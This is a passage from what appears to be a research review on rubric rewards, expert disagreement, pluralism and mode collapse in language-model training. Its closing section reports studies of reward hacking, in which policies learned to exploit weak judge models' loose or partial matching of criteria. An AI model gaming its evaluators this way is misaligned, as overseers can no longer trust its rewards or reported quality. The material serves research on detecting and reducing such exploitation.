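The argument for using rubrics as rewards depends on four claims:

- The quality of an answer divides into parts.
- Experts can name those parts.
- A judge model can recognise them in an output.
- A weighted sum of the parts gives the quality of the whole.

Chen and colleagues include the first claim in their definition of a rubric, whose criteria should be independent of one another. Critics can object that the parts of an interpretation depend on one another. The two abandoned transfer requests support an interpretation of resignation but are hard to explain under one of adaptation. A cautious sentence can be honest in one paragraph and evasive in the next. An expert may judge such details only in light of the whole interpretation.

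A defender of rubrics can reply that criteria only have to be signs of quality, as a high temperature is a sign of illness. The results in medicine and writing support this, since training on criteria improved scores on tests that the criteria weren't written for. But signs are less reliable as training targets, because an output can show the sign without having the quality. Huang and colleagues found that their model quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and they had to add a rubric that penalised this exploitation.

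In the business-proposal experiment, experts' stated criteria mostly failed to help a model predict their scores, which casts doubt on the claim that experts can say what quality consists of. However, developers can ask experts to explain particular grades, which is easier than defining quality in general. Bansal and colleagues did this for a set of rewrites, then tested whether the resulting rubric reproduced grades it hadn't been based on. Developers can discard a rubric that fails this test before training a model on it. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a rubric can match the experts' grades on a hundred examples for the wrong reasons.

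A judge model can recognise the parts only if the criteria are clear enough to apply, and rubrics help with this. Gunjal and colleagues paired answers that practitioners had approved with deliberately altered versions and had judge models choose between them. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. But a planted flaw is usually easier to spot than a weakness in a sincere interpretation.

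PRBench indicates roughly how much error remains. If outputs meet a criterion half the time, a kappa of 0.6 means that the judge and expert agree on 80% of marks. If their disagreements are independent across criteria, the judge and expert would give the same four marks to an interpretation of the nurse's remark only 41% of the time. In the worked example, a judge that accepted the abandoned requests as evidence of fear would raise the score from 0.5 to 0.7 with that one mark.

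Developers could use only features that a program can count. *SlopBench* (2026) does this for the repetitive style readers call AI slop, measuring paragraph rhythm, stock constructions, repeated openings and length. Across 19,928 outputs from 18 models, these measures gave only one model a confident position, at one end of the ranking. The easiest features to check may not distinguish outputs very well.

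### Whether a sum restores the whole

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that the weighted sum can give very different outputs the same score, even when all the marks are correct. The four criteria for the nurse's remark allow 16 patterns of marks but only nine different scores. An output that quotes its evidence and meets no other criterion, positive or negative, gets 0.5. The output in the worked example also gets 0.5, because its 2 points for naming its approach exactly offset the penalty for its invented motive.

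Adding up points also can't capture whether a claim fits its evidence. Suppose a rubric gives *a* points for arguing resignation, *b* for arguing adaptation, *c* for citing the transfer requests and *d* for citing the blackout blinds. The requests support resignation and the blinds support adaptation, so the two well-supported outputs score *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. The two that cite the wrong evidence score *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*. Each pair totals *a* + *b* + *c* + *d*, so no choice of weights can place both well-supported outputs above both badly supported ones.

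An expert can fix this by writing a criterion about the relationship, such as "cites evidence that supports the reading it argues for". The scores can then be summed, but the judge model has to decide what supports what, which is much of the interpretive work that the rubric was meant to simplify. Criteria that preserve the connections between parts of an answer require more of the expert's judgement than smaller, separate criteria do.

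Developers can also replace the weighted sum with another way of combining criteria. Huang and colleagues use vetoes, so that failing a critical criterion cancels the points from all the others. A veto on invented motives would give the worked example a score of 0. Huang and colleagues also give diminishing rewards for doing more of the same thing, and let the value of one criterion depend on another. The implicit method used by Gunjal and colleagues lets the judge decide how to combine the criteria. It did better than their weighted sum, but developers can't trace a low score to a particular criterion.

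Yazdani and colleagues borrow a model from the design of exams. Each criterion gets a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the criterion separates good outputs from poor ones. In the standard version of this model, the chance that an output of quality q meets a criterion with discrimination a and difficulty b is

P(met) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(q − b)))

The estimate of quality still depends on a weighted sum of the marks, but the weights are now the discriminations, so ties are rarer and criteria that reveal more about quality count for more. However, the method assumes that all the criteria are signs of a single quality. An expert who can't rank a good argument for resignation against a good argument for adaptation has reason to reject that assumption.

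The exact weights may matter less than these problems suggest. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional, the HealthBench score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Weights make little difference when good answers tend to meet most criteria and poor answers tend to meet few. This pattern may be common in medicine. Weights matter more in tasks where competent people sacrifice one virtue for another.

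Experts can disagree about a text's overall quality even when they use the same list of criteria. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) drew on a survey of 19 practitioners in fields including writing, journalism and philosophy to compile a taxonomy of the faults that make text seem like slop. Expert writers then marked faults in news articles and other texts. According to *SlopBench*, the kappa between pairs of annotators on whether a text was slop ranged from −0.15 to 0.29, so some pairs agreed less often than chance. A weighted sum of the faults, with fixed weights, can represent one annotator's way of combining them or a compromise that no annotator holds.

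### Criteria learned from expert writing

Experts may not need to name any criteria if a model can work them out from what experts have written. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta (2026) tested this idea in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from each academic paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. They assumed that a good judge would usually prefer the original.

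The judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, preferred the model's text to the original section in 63.5% to 84.6% of direct comparisons, depending on which model wrote the text and which one judged it. When they used rubrics that followed instructions written by GPT-5.6, the model's text scored higher every time. The criteria listed claims and results that a section had to mention, so text that summarised the whole paper scored well, and human authors lost points for leaving things out on purpose. If the original sections were better, scoring them on these separate criteria made the judgement worse than comparing the versions directly.

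The researchers then had another model, Kimi K2.6, repeatedly revise the instructions for writing rubrics so that human-written sections would outscore model-written ones, using only 52 examples from 13 papers. On the papers held back for validation, the average score of human-written sections rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of model-written sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new criteria rewarded careful selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

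On a scale where the human text scores 10, training Qwen3.5-27B on the learned criteria with GRPO raised its score from 8.1 to 9.6 for paper sections and from 2.8 to 8.2 for continuing stories. On Wikipedia sections, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9 without this training.

A rubric optimised to rank human text above a model's may detect human authorship instead of quality. Li and colleagues at Meta told the optimising model to avoid "superficial tells" and tested the resulting rubric on human papers of different quality. Well-written papers outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points, average ones by 0.95 and poorly written ones by 0.37. The margin wouldn't shrink with quality if the rubric detected only authorship, so the criteria seem to capture something about quality.

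The criteria also did not keep sentences from growing too long. As the story score rose to 8.2, the average sentence went from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human originals. A second reward, computed by a program that compared features such as sentence length with the human text, brought the average down to about 20 without lowering the rubric score. The choice of judge also mattered, since a weaker judge using the same kind of learned criteria still ranked a model's stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones on average.

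Only 38 human comparisons test whether readers prefer the results. The Meta researchers compared texts from the trained and untrained models without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's text for 16 of 18 sections of their own papers and 19 of 20 story continuations. These results are too lopsided to be luck, but the judges had designed the method and knew what its criteria rewarded, and those who judged the stories weren't literary experts. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so no human judgement supports the score of 9.6 out of 10 relative to human authors.

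A developer could try the same approach on interpretation, using published criticism as the expert writing. For Wordsworth's "A slumber did my spirit seal", the expert text might be Cleanth Brooks's account of the horror in the last lines. But criteria trained to rank Brooks's account above a model's could also favor readings that find horror over readings that find consolation, unless the examples include equally good essays for Bateson's consoling reading.

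## Rewarding more than one acceptable answer

Consulting several experts can keep a reward from favouring one critic's reading. But GRPO needs a single number for each output, so a developer still has to combine the experts' scores. The rule for combining them can determine which reading the model learns to give.

### Three experts and four rules

Suppose three experts score the readings of the nurse's remark from 0 to 10. Experts 1 and 3 study power in the workplace, and Expert 2 studies how people adjust to shift work.

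| | A: resignation | B: ambivalence | C: adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Expert 2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Expert 3 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Average | 6.7 | 6 | 4 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Experts giving 6 or more | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Reading A has the highest average score. If GRPO sampled one output for each reading and used the averages as rewards, the advantages would be 0.98 for A, 0.39 for B and −1.37 for C. Training would make C less probable, although one expert gave it full marks.

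Averaging assumes a point means the same thing from every expert. Suppose Experts 1 and 3 kept their rankings but scored more cautiously, each giving A, B and C scores of 7, 6 and 5. The averages would become 4.7, 6 and 6.7, and C would have the highest. A developer could rescale every expert's scores to the same average and spread, but that assumes all the experts feel equally strongly.

A worst-case rule scores each reading by its lowest mark, which favours B. It gives priority to the most dissatisfied expert, which makes sense if a bad answer could harm someone. But in interpretation, it tends to reward bland compromise. No expert here thinks B is the best reading, and a model trained this way may learn to avoid strong claims that any expert might dislike. The rule also gives every expert a veto. If one had given B a 0, all three readings would tie at 0 and the model would learn nothing.

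Majority acceptance gives the same reward to every reading that most of the experts score at 6 or more, so A and B both pass. It assumes that experts mean the same thing by a 6 and that differences above that threshold don't matter. Raising the threshold to 7 would leave only A. The result also depends on who is on the panel. With two specialists in shift work and one in workplace power, C would pass and A would fail.

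The developer can also make the reward depend on the expert's approach. The model then earns a high reward for A when the prompt asks about workplace power, and for C when it asks how people cope. This comes closest to the definition of an admissible answer, since a reading needs support from only one recognised approach. But the developer has to know each expert's approach and decide which approaches to recognise. Dividing the panel also leaves fewer people to catch mistakes, and in this example only one expert's judgement supports C.

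### Answers that a single winner discards

In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often a rule that keeps only the best-supported answer discards others that most judges accept. They chose Malaysia because its regional, religious and linguistic communities can reasonably expect different answers. If asked when the country became independent, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence. Another may say 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A reward that accepts only one answer might treat 1963 as a mistake.

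The researchers took topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts and had a language model write prompts about them. They used three language models to produce three responses to each prompt. Three participants, assigned at random, marked each response as acceptable or not and gave a brief reason. They could accept all three or none. After the researchers removed incoherent prompts and incomplete sets of judgements, 107 prompts and 20 participants remained.

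On 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two responses had majority support, so picking one winner would discard a response that most of its judges accepted. Only 21 prompts had exactly one such response, and one had none. Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of the 321 cases. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for example, all three participants accepted practical advice about corporate life, and two also accepted a response about the tension between national identity and business communication. If the researchers had made participants choose one response, the data would not have shown which others they found acceptable.

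The 79% figure largely reflects how readily participants accepted responses, which they did 65% of the time. If each participant had accepted each response independently with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The figure therefore doesn't show that people were applying distinct cultural approaches. Their written reasons suggest that some were, but the published examples are only illustrations. The researchers also wanted one response to agree, one to disagree and one to take a balanced position, but the models sometimes gave similarly cautious answers, so accepting two responses didn't always mean accepting two interpretations.

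The study also can't show what effect training on these judgements would have, because the researchers trained neither a reward model nor a policy. A reward model can give two accepted responses nearly equal scores, so it doesn't have to discard the second choice. The participants were members of the public, chosen for their range of backgrounds and ages rather than for expertise.

### What pooled comparisons reward

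Developers who collect comparisons instead of scores are also combining opinions, even if they never choose a rule for doing so. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies hidden context, which is anything that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who the judge is. It proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on choices affected by hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score.

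On the panel of three, A wins two-thirds of its comparisons on average, B wins half and C wins a third. Pooled comparisons therefore favour A, as the average score does. The fitted rewards are evenly spaced, so GRPO would give B an advantage of zero, although every expert found B acceptable.

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to American colleges, trained on feedback from mostly well-off users. The well-off users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose including the information lowers each well-off student's satisfaction by 1 point but raises it by 20 points for each of the others, who make up a fifth of the users. Average satisfaction rises by 3.2 points, yet answers with the information lose 80% of comparisons with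 answers that leave it out, so the reward model learns to score them lower.

The pooled ranking can differ from both the average and the majority. Suppose three experts score Readings A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, and two others score them at 4, 6 and 5. A has the highest average, and three of the five experts prefer it to each of the alternatives. But B ranks first by Borda count, with 70% to A's 60%, because all five experts prefer B to C. Without C in the data, A would have come first. A reading's reward can therefore depend on which other readings the policy produced when the developer collected the comparisons.

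Experts who understand this can exploit it. On the panel of three, Expert 2 likes C best but would rather see B win than A. Expert 2 could raise B's Borda count to equal A's by pretending to prefer B to C.

Pooling does rank answers by their average value when the hidden influences add the same kind of random error to every answer. This would be true of tired experts who misjudge all interpretations equally, but not of experts with different approaches. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) examines how far training on pooled preferences can fall short of the best achievable average. It finds a better guarantee for Nash learning from human feedback, a method based on game theory, than for standard training with a reward model.

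### Rewards that keep the disagreement

A reward model can estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Siththaranjan and colleagues built one version that predicts a mean and a variance, and another that assigns a probability to each of several score levels. They tested both on data in which some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and the reward model's input did not show which standard applied.

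The mean-and-variance model detected the mixture of standards. When the researchers trained it on one standard at a time, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the estimated variation in scores for one and 77% for the other. When they combined the standards, this fell to 53%. They also tested responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25% of the prompts. The version with score levels did so for 13% when the researchers used the low end of its predicted range as the reward. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

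Pessimism makes sense when a high score from one group may hide a danger. For the nurse's remark, it would work much like the worst-case rule and favour B, the only reading on which the experts' scores agree. A developer can instead use a wide range of scores to decide which interpretations to send back to the experts, with a request to explain their approach.

Comparisons alone can't determine the size of these ranges, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted choices unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding two yes-or-no labels for individual answers, one for whether the answer's quality reaches a lower threshold and one for whether it reaches an upper threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 8, and scores follow a bell curve. If 84% of experts place an interpretation above the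 lower threshold and 16% place it above the upper one, its mean is 6 and its standard deviation is 2. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 6 but the standard deviation is 4, so the experts are more divided.

Fang and colleagues report improvements in both reward models and trained policies on four datasets with split votes. However, their threshold labels came from other reward models and judge models, so the estimated disagreement may partly reflect how those models score. Experts could instead supply the labels by saying whether a colleague could defend an interpretation and whether it is excellent.

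Some methods use several reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small set, chosen so that the share of models that score one answer above another matches the share of people who prefer that answer. The paper proves that the number of models needed depends on the precision required, so it doesn't have to grow with the number of judges. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts people into groups. It assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats. It then trains the policy to raise the average reward of whichever group the policy currently serves worst.

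They showed that without such a method, a reward model can predict a minority's preferences poorly. When two groups with different preferences were equally large, a single reward model predicted the choices of one group with 67% accuracy and the other with 70%. When the first group was ten times the size of the second, accuracy was 72% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than random guessing.

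Across three pairs of groups, policies trained on the ten-to-one data beat the original model only about 45% of the time when judged by the minority's preferences. Max-min policies beat it 56% to 60% of the time. Policies trained with a single reward learned from equal groups are a fairer comparison, and they beat it 52% to 54% of the time by the same measure. These margins are small for a test with 50 instructions, and GPT-4 both simulated the people giving feedback and judged the results.

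Max-min training doesn't always produce a compromise, because it applies to the policy's average performance and not to each output. If the panel of three had given B a 4 instead of a 6, a policy that always answered B would score 4 with every expert. One that answered A half the time and C half the time would average 5 with Experts 1 and 2 and 6 with Expert 3. The max-min policy would then alternate between A and C, the two readings the experts favour.

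### The case for one pooled reward

Experts make mistakes, and pooling their judgments cancels some of them. If one reading is better and each expert independently recognises it 62% of the time, a majority of nine experts will be right about 77% of the time. Treating each expert as representing a separate approach would preserve every error. Pooling also limits the influence of extreme opinions. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that limiting this influence hurts the students who need Pell Grants, but that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

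Splitting the data into groups also makes each estimate less certain, according to *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works. The groups may not explain much of the disagreement either. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained about 2%. Because the prompts ranged from harmless to clearly dangerous, they were bound to explain much more than the traits did. Predictions tailored to individual raters still beat predictions of the consensus. People therefore differ in consistent ways that broad traits hardly capture, so a developer who knows only that an expert used to be a nurse may not be able to guess how that expert reads the remark.

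Wu and Bodhwani accept that pooling can be useful when a system must finally choose an action. A hospital deciding whether to change the rota, for instance, can't act on three readings at once.

A developer can pool experts' judgements on some points and not others. Researchers who study workplace power and researchers who study coping can agree that a quotation must be accurate and that an interpretation shouldn't invent a motive. Pooling their judgements on those points reduces error without removing either group's reading. The developer can then make the reward for interpreting a quotation as resignation rather than adaptation depend on the approach named in the prompt, or leave that reward out.

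### Three ways for a model to be plural

Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims that developers often treat as one. A model can present several views in one answer, which they call Overton pluralism, after the range of opinions a public regards as acceptable. When asked the same question repeatedly, it can give different answers in the proportions found in some population (distributional pluralism). Or it can follow a perspective the user specifies (steerable pluralism).

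An answer about the nurse that sets out resignation, ambivalence and adaptation, each with its evidence, shows the reader the whole range of readings. An answer about Malaysia's independence can also explain both dates. But *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) notes that adding one group's view can reduce another group's approval, and that longer answers are harder to read. In interpretive tasks, an answer that presents several readings may also fail to weigh them against one another.

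Whether an answer that includes several viewpoints scores well depends on what the judge is told to look for. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains models to give such answers and evaluates them on an existing benchmark. The benchmark's judge model originally estimated whether a user would feel that the whole response represented their view, which often favoured one-sided answers. The researchers changed the instructions so that the judge looked for at least one perspective that matched the user's. Under the original instructions, an expert who favours adaptation might reject an answer that sets out three readings, but they might accept it under the new ones. The new instructions could also reward a model that mentions adaptation in one sentence and gives no evidence for it.

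Varied answers are more useful to a researcher who samples the model ten times and compares the results than to someone who asks once, gets "resignation", and never learns that there were other readings. Matching a population's proportions is also a strange target for expert judgement. A model should not answer A two-thirds of the time just because two of the three experts on the panel prefer it. Requiring every admissible reading to appear reasonably often would be more sensible.

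A model that follows a stated approach lets the user choose the kind of reading they want. Testing whether a model does this requires checking each approach separately. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of two equally large groups, one choosing an option 80% of the time and the other 20%. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still matches the overall figure of 50%.

A model may also adapt to the user's opinion instead of the requested approach. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that a system can seem pluralistic across its users while telling each one what they already believe. For example, a hospital manager who hints that staff are coping well would get a reading of adaptation, and a union representative would get a reading of resignation. A developer can reduce this risk by rewarding answers that address the evidence against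 their own reading.

These aims need different rewards. A rubric can include a criterion for discussing a rival reading, and if the prompt names an approach, the reward can be conditioned on that approach. Variety across samples is harder to reward because each output is scored without comparing it to the others.

### Why training narrows the range

The usual training objective tends to favour one reading even when the experts consider another almost as good. With a KL penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximises

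Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sums run over all possible outputs y, R(y) is an output's reward, π₀(y) is its probability before training, and β is the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy in a few steps:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add the term λ(Σ π(y) − 1), where λ is a constant to be found.
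2. At the maximum, a small change in any π(y) makes no difference. Differentiating with respect to π(y) and setting the result to zero gives R(y) − β(log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.
3. Rearranging gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y) / β + a constant that is the same for every output.
4. Taking exponentials shows that π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) exp(R(y) / β).

The constant cancels when we compare two outputs:

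odds of A over C after training = odds before training × exp((R(A) − R(C)) / β)

Suppose readings A and C start out equally likely, and treat each as a single output. An expert gives A 8 out of 10 and C 7, which become rewards of 0.8 and 0.7. With β at 0.1, the odds of A over C are exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, so the trained model gives C about 27% of the time. With β at 0.02, the odds are exp(5), or about 148 to 1, and the model gives C less than 1% of the time. The expert's scores are the same in both cases, so whether the model keeps giving a reading the expert accepted depends on β, which the developer may have chosen for quite different reasons.

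GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this result to explain why trained models so often settle on one kind of answer, a problem known as mode collapse. Even if A and C earn the same reward, a model that gives A nine times as often as C before training will still do so afterward, whatever the value of β. Experts who value both readings equally would need to give C a higher reward to make it appear as often as A.

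The formula shows that a stronger penalty keeps more of the starting variety, although the paper's title may suggest that the penalty causes the collapse. Without any penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the output with the highest reward, however small its lead. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the aim of maximising average reward and treats the penalty as opposing that aim.

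Pass-or-fail rewards give all acceptable answers the same score, so in theory training should remove the failures and leave the relative odds of the remaining answers unchanged. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues, however, that a real model may be unable to represent that policy exactly. When the penalty for moving away from the starting model (β) is small, any reduction in failures outweighs staying close to that model, and the easiest way to avoid failures may be to repeat a few safe answers.

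These results describe the policy that training would eventually reach, but developers usually stop training before then. GRPO also standardises the rewards in each group, so the formula applies to it only roughly. Measuring how much variety models actually lose requires experiments.

### How much variety models lose

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the loss of variety through Olmo 3, a family of open models available at each stage of training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The Think version, which learns to reason before it answers, kept 38% of the original model's variety, and the Instruct version, which answers directly, kept 34%. A third line of models, which went straight from the original model to reinforcement learning, kept 93%.

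Reinforcement learning therefore caused little of the loss of variety here. Think lost 62% of its variety when it learned to imitate answers from two other models. Instruct lost 38% at that stage and another 23% when it trained directly on preferred and rejected answers, but only 5% during reinforcement learning. These models' rewards came mostly from tasks with checkable answers, so they did little to train the models to favour one story or opinion over another.

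A learned reward for quality can reduce variety much more. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO and a reward model that scored general writing and conversation. The average number of distinct answers per prompt fell from 5.28 to 2.08. For the larger Llama 3.3 70B, it fell from 2.95 to 2.31. The two studies used different models and measures, but they suggest that the amount of narrowing depends on what the reward distinguishes. This is worrying for interpretive tasks, where the reward has to score the content of every answer.

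Some of the lost variety is an improvement, as when a model stops claiming that the nurse loves nights. Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of wrong answers from the narrowing among correct ones on tasks with checkable answers. On a test of following instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained when they looked only at correct outputs, compared with 38% on a programming test. In story-writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model chose the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The trained models also told more similar stories in more varied language, which can hide the narrowing.

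*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) studied more than 70 models using a collection of 26,000 real open-ended queries, and argues that different models also converge on similar ideas. It also found that reward models and judge models matched human ratings poorly when people disagreed about answers of similar overall quality, which is where reliable rewards matter most in interpretive tasks.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how the original Artificial Hivemind study measured convergence. That study counted two answers as similar if their similarity score passed 0.8, and compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. But answers to the same prompt naturally share a topic and format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs expressing different ideas about the same prompt also passed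 the threshold. The original study's pairs still passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but nobody can say whether it is unusual without comparable answers from people.

Models can have strong defaults. In one study, 15 models were asked for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 responses included a river. But less common images also appeared, and changing the prompt reliably increased variety, so a narrow default doesn't prove that a model can't give other answers. A model that always reads the nurse's remark as resignation may still argue well for reading it as adaptation when asked.

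### Rewards that protect variety

Li, Zhang and colleagues' method, Darling, scores variety across the group of outputs that GRPO already samples. A classifier sorts the outputs into sets with the same meaning. Each output's diversity is the share of the other outputs that differ from it, and its reward is

reward = quality × diversity

Suppose a group contains three versions of Reading A, each with a quality of 0.6, and one Reading C with a quality of 0.5. Each version of A differs from only one of the three other outputs, so its quality is multiplied by 1/3, giving a reward of 0.2. Reading C differs from all three, so its reward is 0.5. Training on these rewards makes C more probable, although training on quality alone would have made it less probable.

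With Darling, the 8-billion-parameter Llama gave 5.49 distinct answers per prompt, slightly more than before training. Its score on AlpacaEval, a general test of response quality, reached 55.2%, compared with 48.7% with ordinary GRPO and 31.9% before training. The researchers suggest that variety helped the model explore and find better answers. Language models judged the quality, so human readers might not agree.

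Multiplying quality by diversity can also reward a bad answer for being unusual. If Reading C in the example were instead the claim that the nurse loves nights, with a quality of 0.25, its reward would be 0.25, higher than the 0.2 for each sound version of Reading A.

*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) avoids this by adding a diversity reward only when an output reaches a minimum quality. With a minimum of 0.5, the love of nights would get 0.25 and no bonus, while each version of A would get 0.6 plus its diversity of 1/3, or 0.93. In the experiments, the bonus depended on variety in genre, style, tone, and named characters or places. The bonus and extra training on fiction together raised measures of diversity by more than 9% on average compared with other methods, while maintaining the stories' overall quality.

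Their minimum was easy to meet. It depended mainly on whether a story followed the prompt, was complete and contained no comments about the writing process. The bonus also favoured an even spread of genres, which suits fiction better than interpretation. If an interview contains almost no evidence of ambivalence, a model shouldn't have to argue for it as often as for resignation. For interpretations, the minimum would have to come from experts' judgements of which answers a colleague could defend.

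Developers can also change the reward using the formula for the best policy. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the rewards of good outputs that the starting model rarely gives. If A and C are equally good but A is initially nine times as likely, C needs a bonus of β log 9 (0.22 when β is 0.1) to become as likely as A. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each reward by the output's current probability. Without a penalty, this makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards, so two readings with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5 would appear about 55% and 45% of the time.

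Another approach combines pairwise comparisons with a reward for variety. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) tested this on role-playing and found that the model's outputs lost variety more slowly than under GRPO.

All of these methods need a way to distinguish a different answer from a rewording of the same one. For stories, genre and characters provide a rough guide, and Solati Dehkordi and Lampos found that their judge model matched human labels about 90% of the time. Interpretations are harder to sort. "The nurse has given up asking" and "the nurse has made peace with the rota" could both describe resignation, or the second could mean that the nurse has adapted. Experts would have to decide which differences count before a developer could reward them.

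## When the reward rises and quality falls

Rewarding variety does little good if the scores for quality are wrong. Over-optimisation, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while quality falls, can begin with the judge model, the criteria or the experts themselves. An interpretation of the nurse's remark, "I don't mind the night shifts any more", could go wrong in each of these ways:

- The judge model misapplies the criteria. The rubric asks for an answer to the passage that counts against the reading. An output arguing for resignation remarks that night work has its attractions, without mentioning the quiet ward, and the judge marks the criterion as met.
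- The criteria omit something that matters. Another output meets every criterion, but it runs to three pages and quotes nearly everything the nurse said about nights. No criterion deducts points for burying the argument.
- A poor answer persuades the expert. A fluent output argues that the nurse loves nights. It quotes the line about the quiet ward and leaves out the nurse's later statement that a day post would be welcome. A busy expert approves it.

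A more accurate judge would catch the first output but not the second. A better judge and a longer rubric might both miss the third, because developers build them to reproduce experts' approval.

### When the judge misapplies the criteria

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. At Scale AI, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same outputs against the same rubrics, but the training did not use its marks. In a test before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria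 and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel models reject, counted by weight:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

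Suppose the judge newly gives interpretations of the nurse's remark credit for quoting their evidence (weight 3), answering the passage that counts against them (weight 3) and naming their approach (weight 2). If the whole panel rejects only the credit for answering the passage, the exploitation rate is 3/(3 + 3 + 2), or 37.5%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

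The 65% rate covers only new credits, so it doesn't mean that 65% of the reward was undeserved. The rate could also rise because real improvement slows, which makes the judge's random errors a larger share of new credits. But other measures also got worse. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's reward rose almost to the end. The model's score on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by clinicians, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

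Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. The table gives an example of each of the three types, based on the nurse's remark.

| Judging error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks about the transfer requests and the blackout blinds, but the output discusses only the requests |
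| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks the output to say that "any more" implies a change, but the output only quotes the sentence |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion asks about the quiet ward, but the output says only that some people like working at night |

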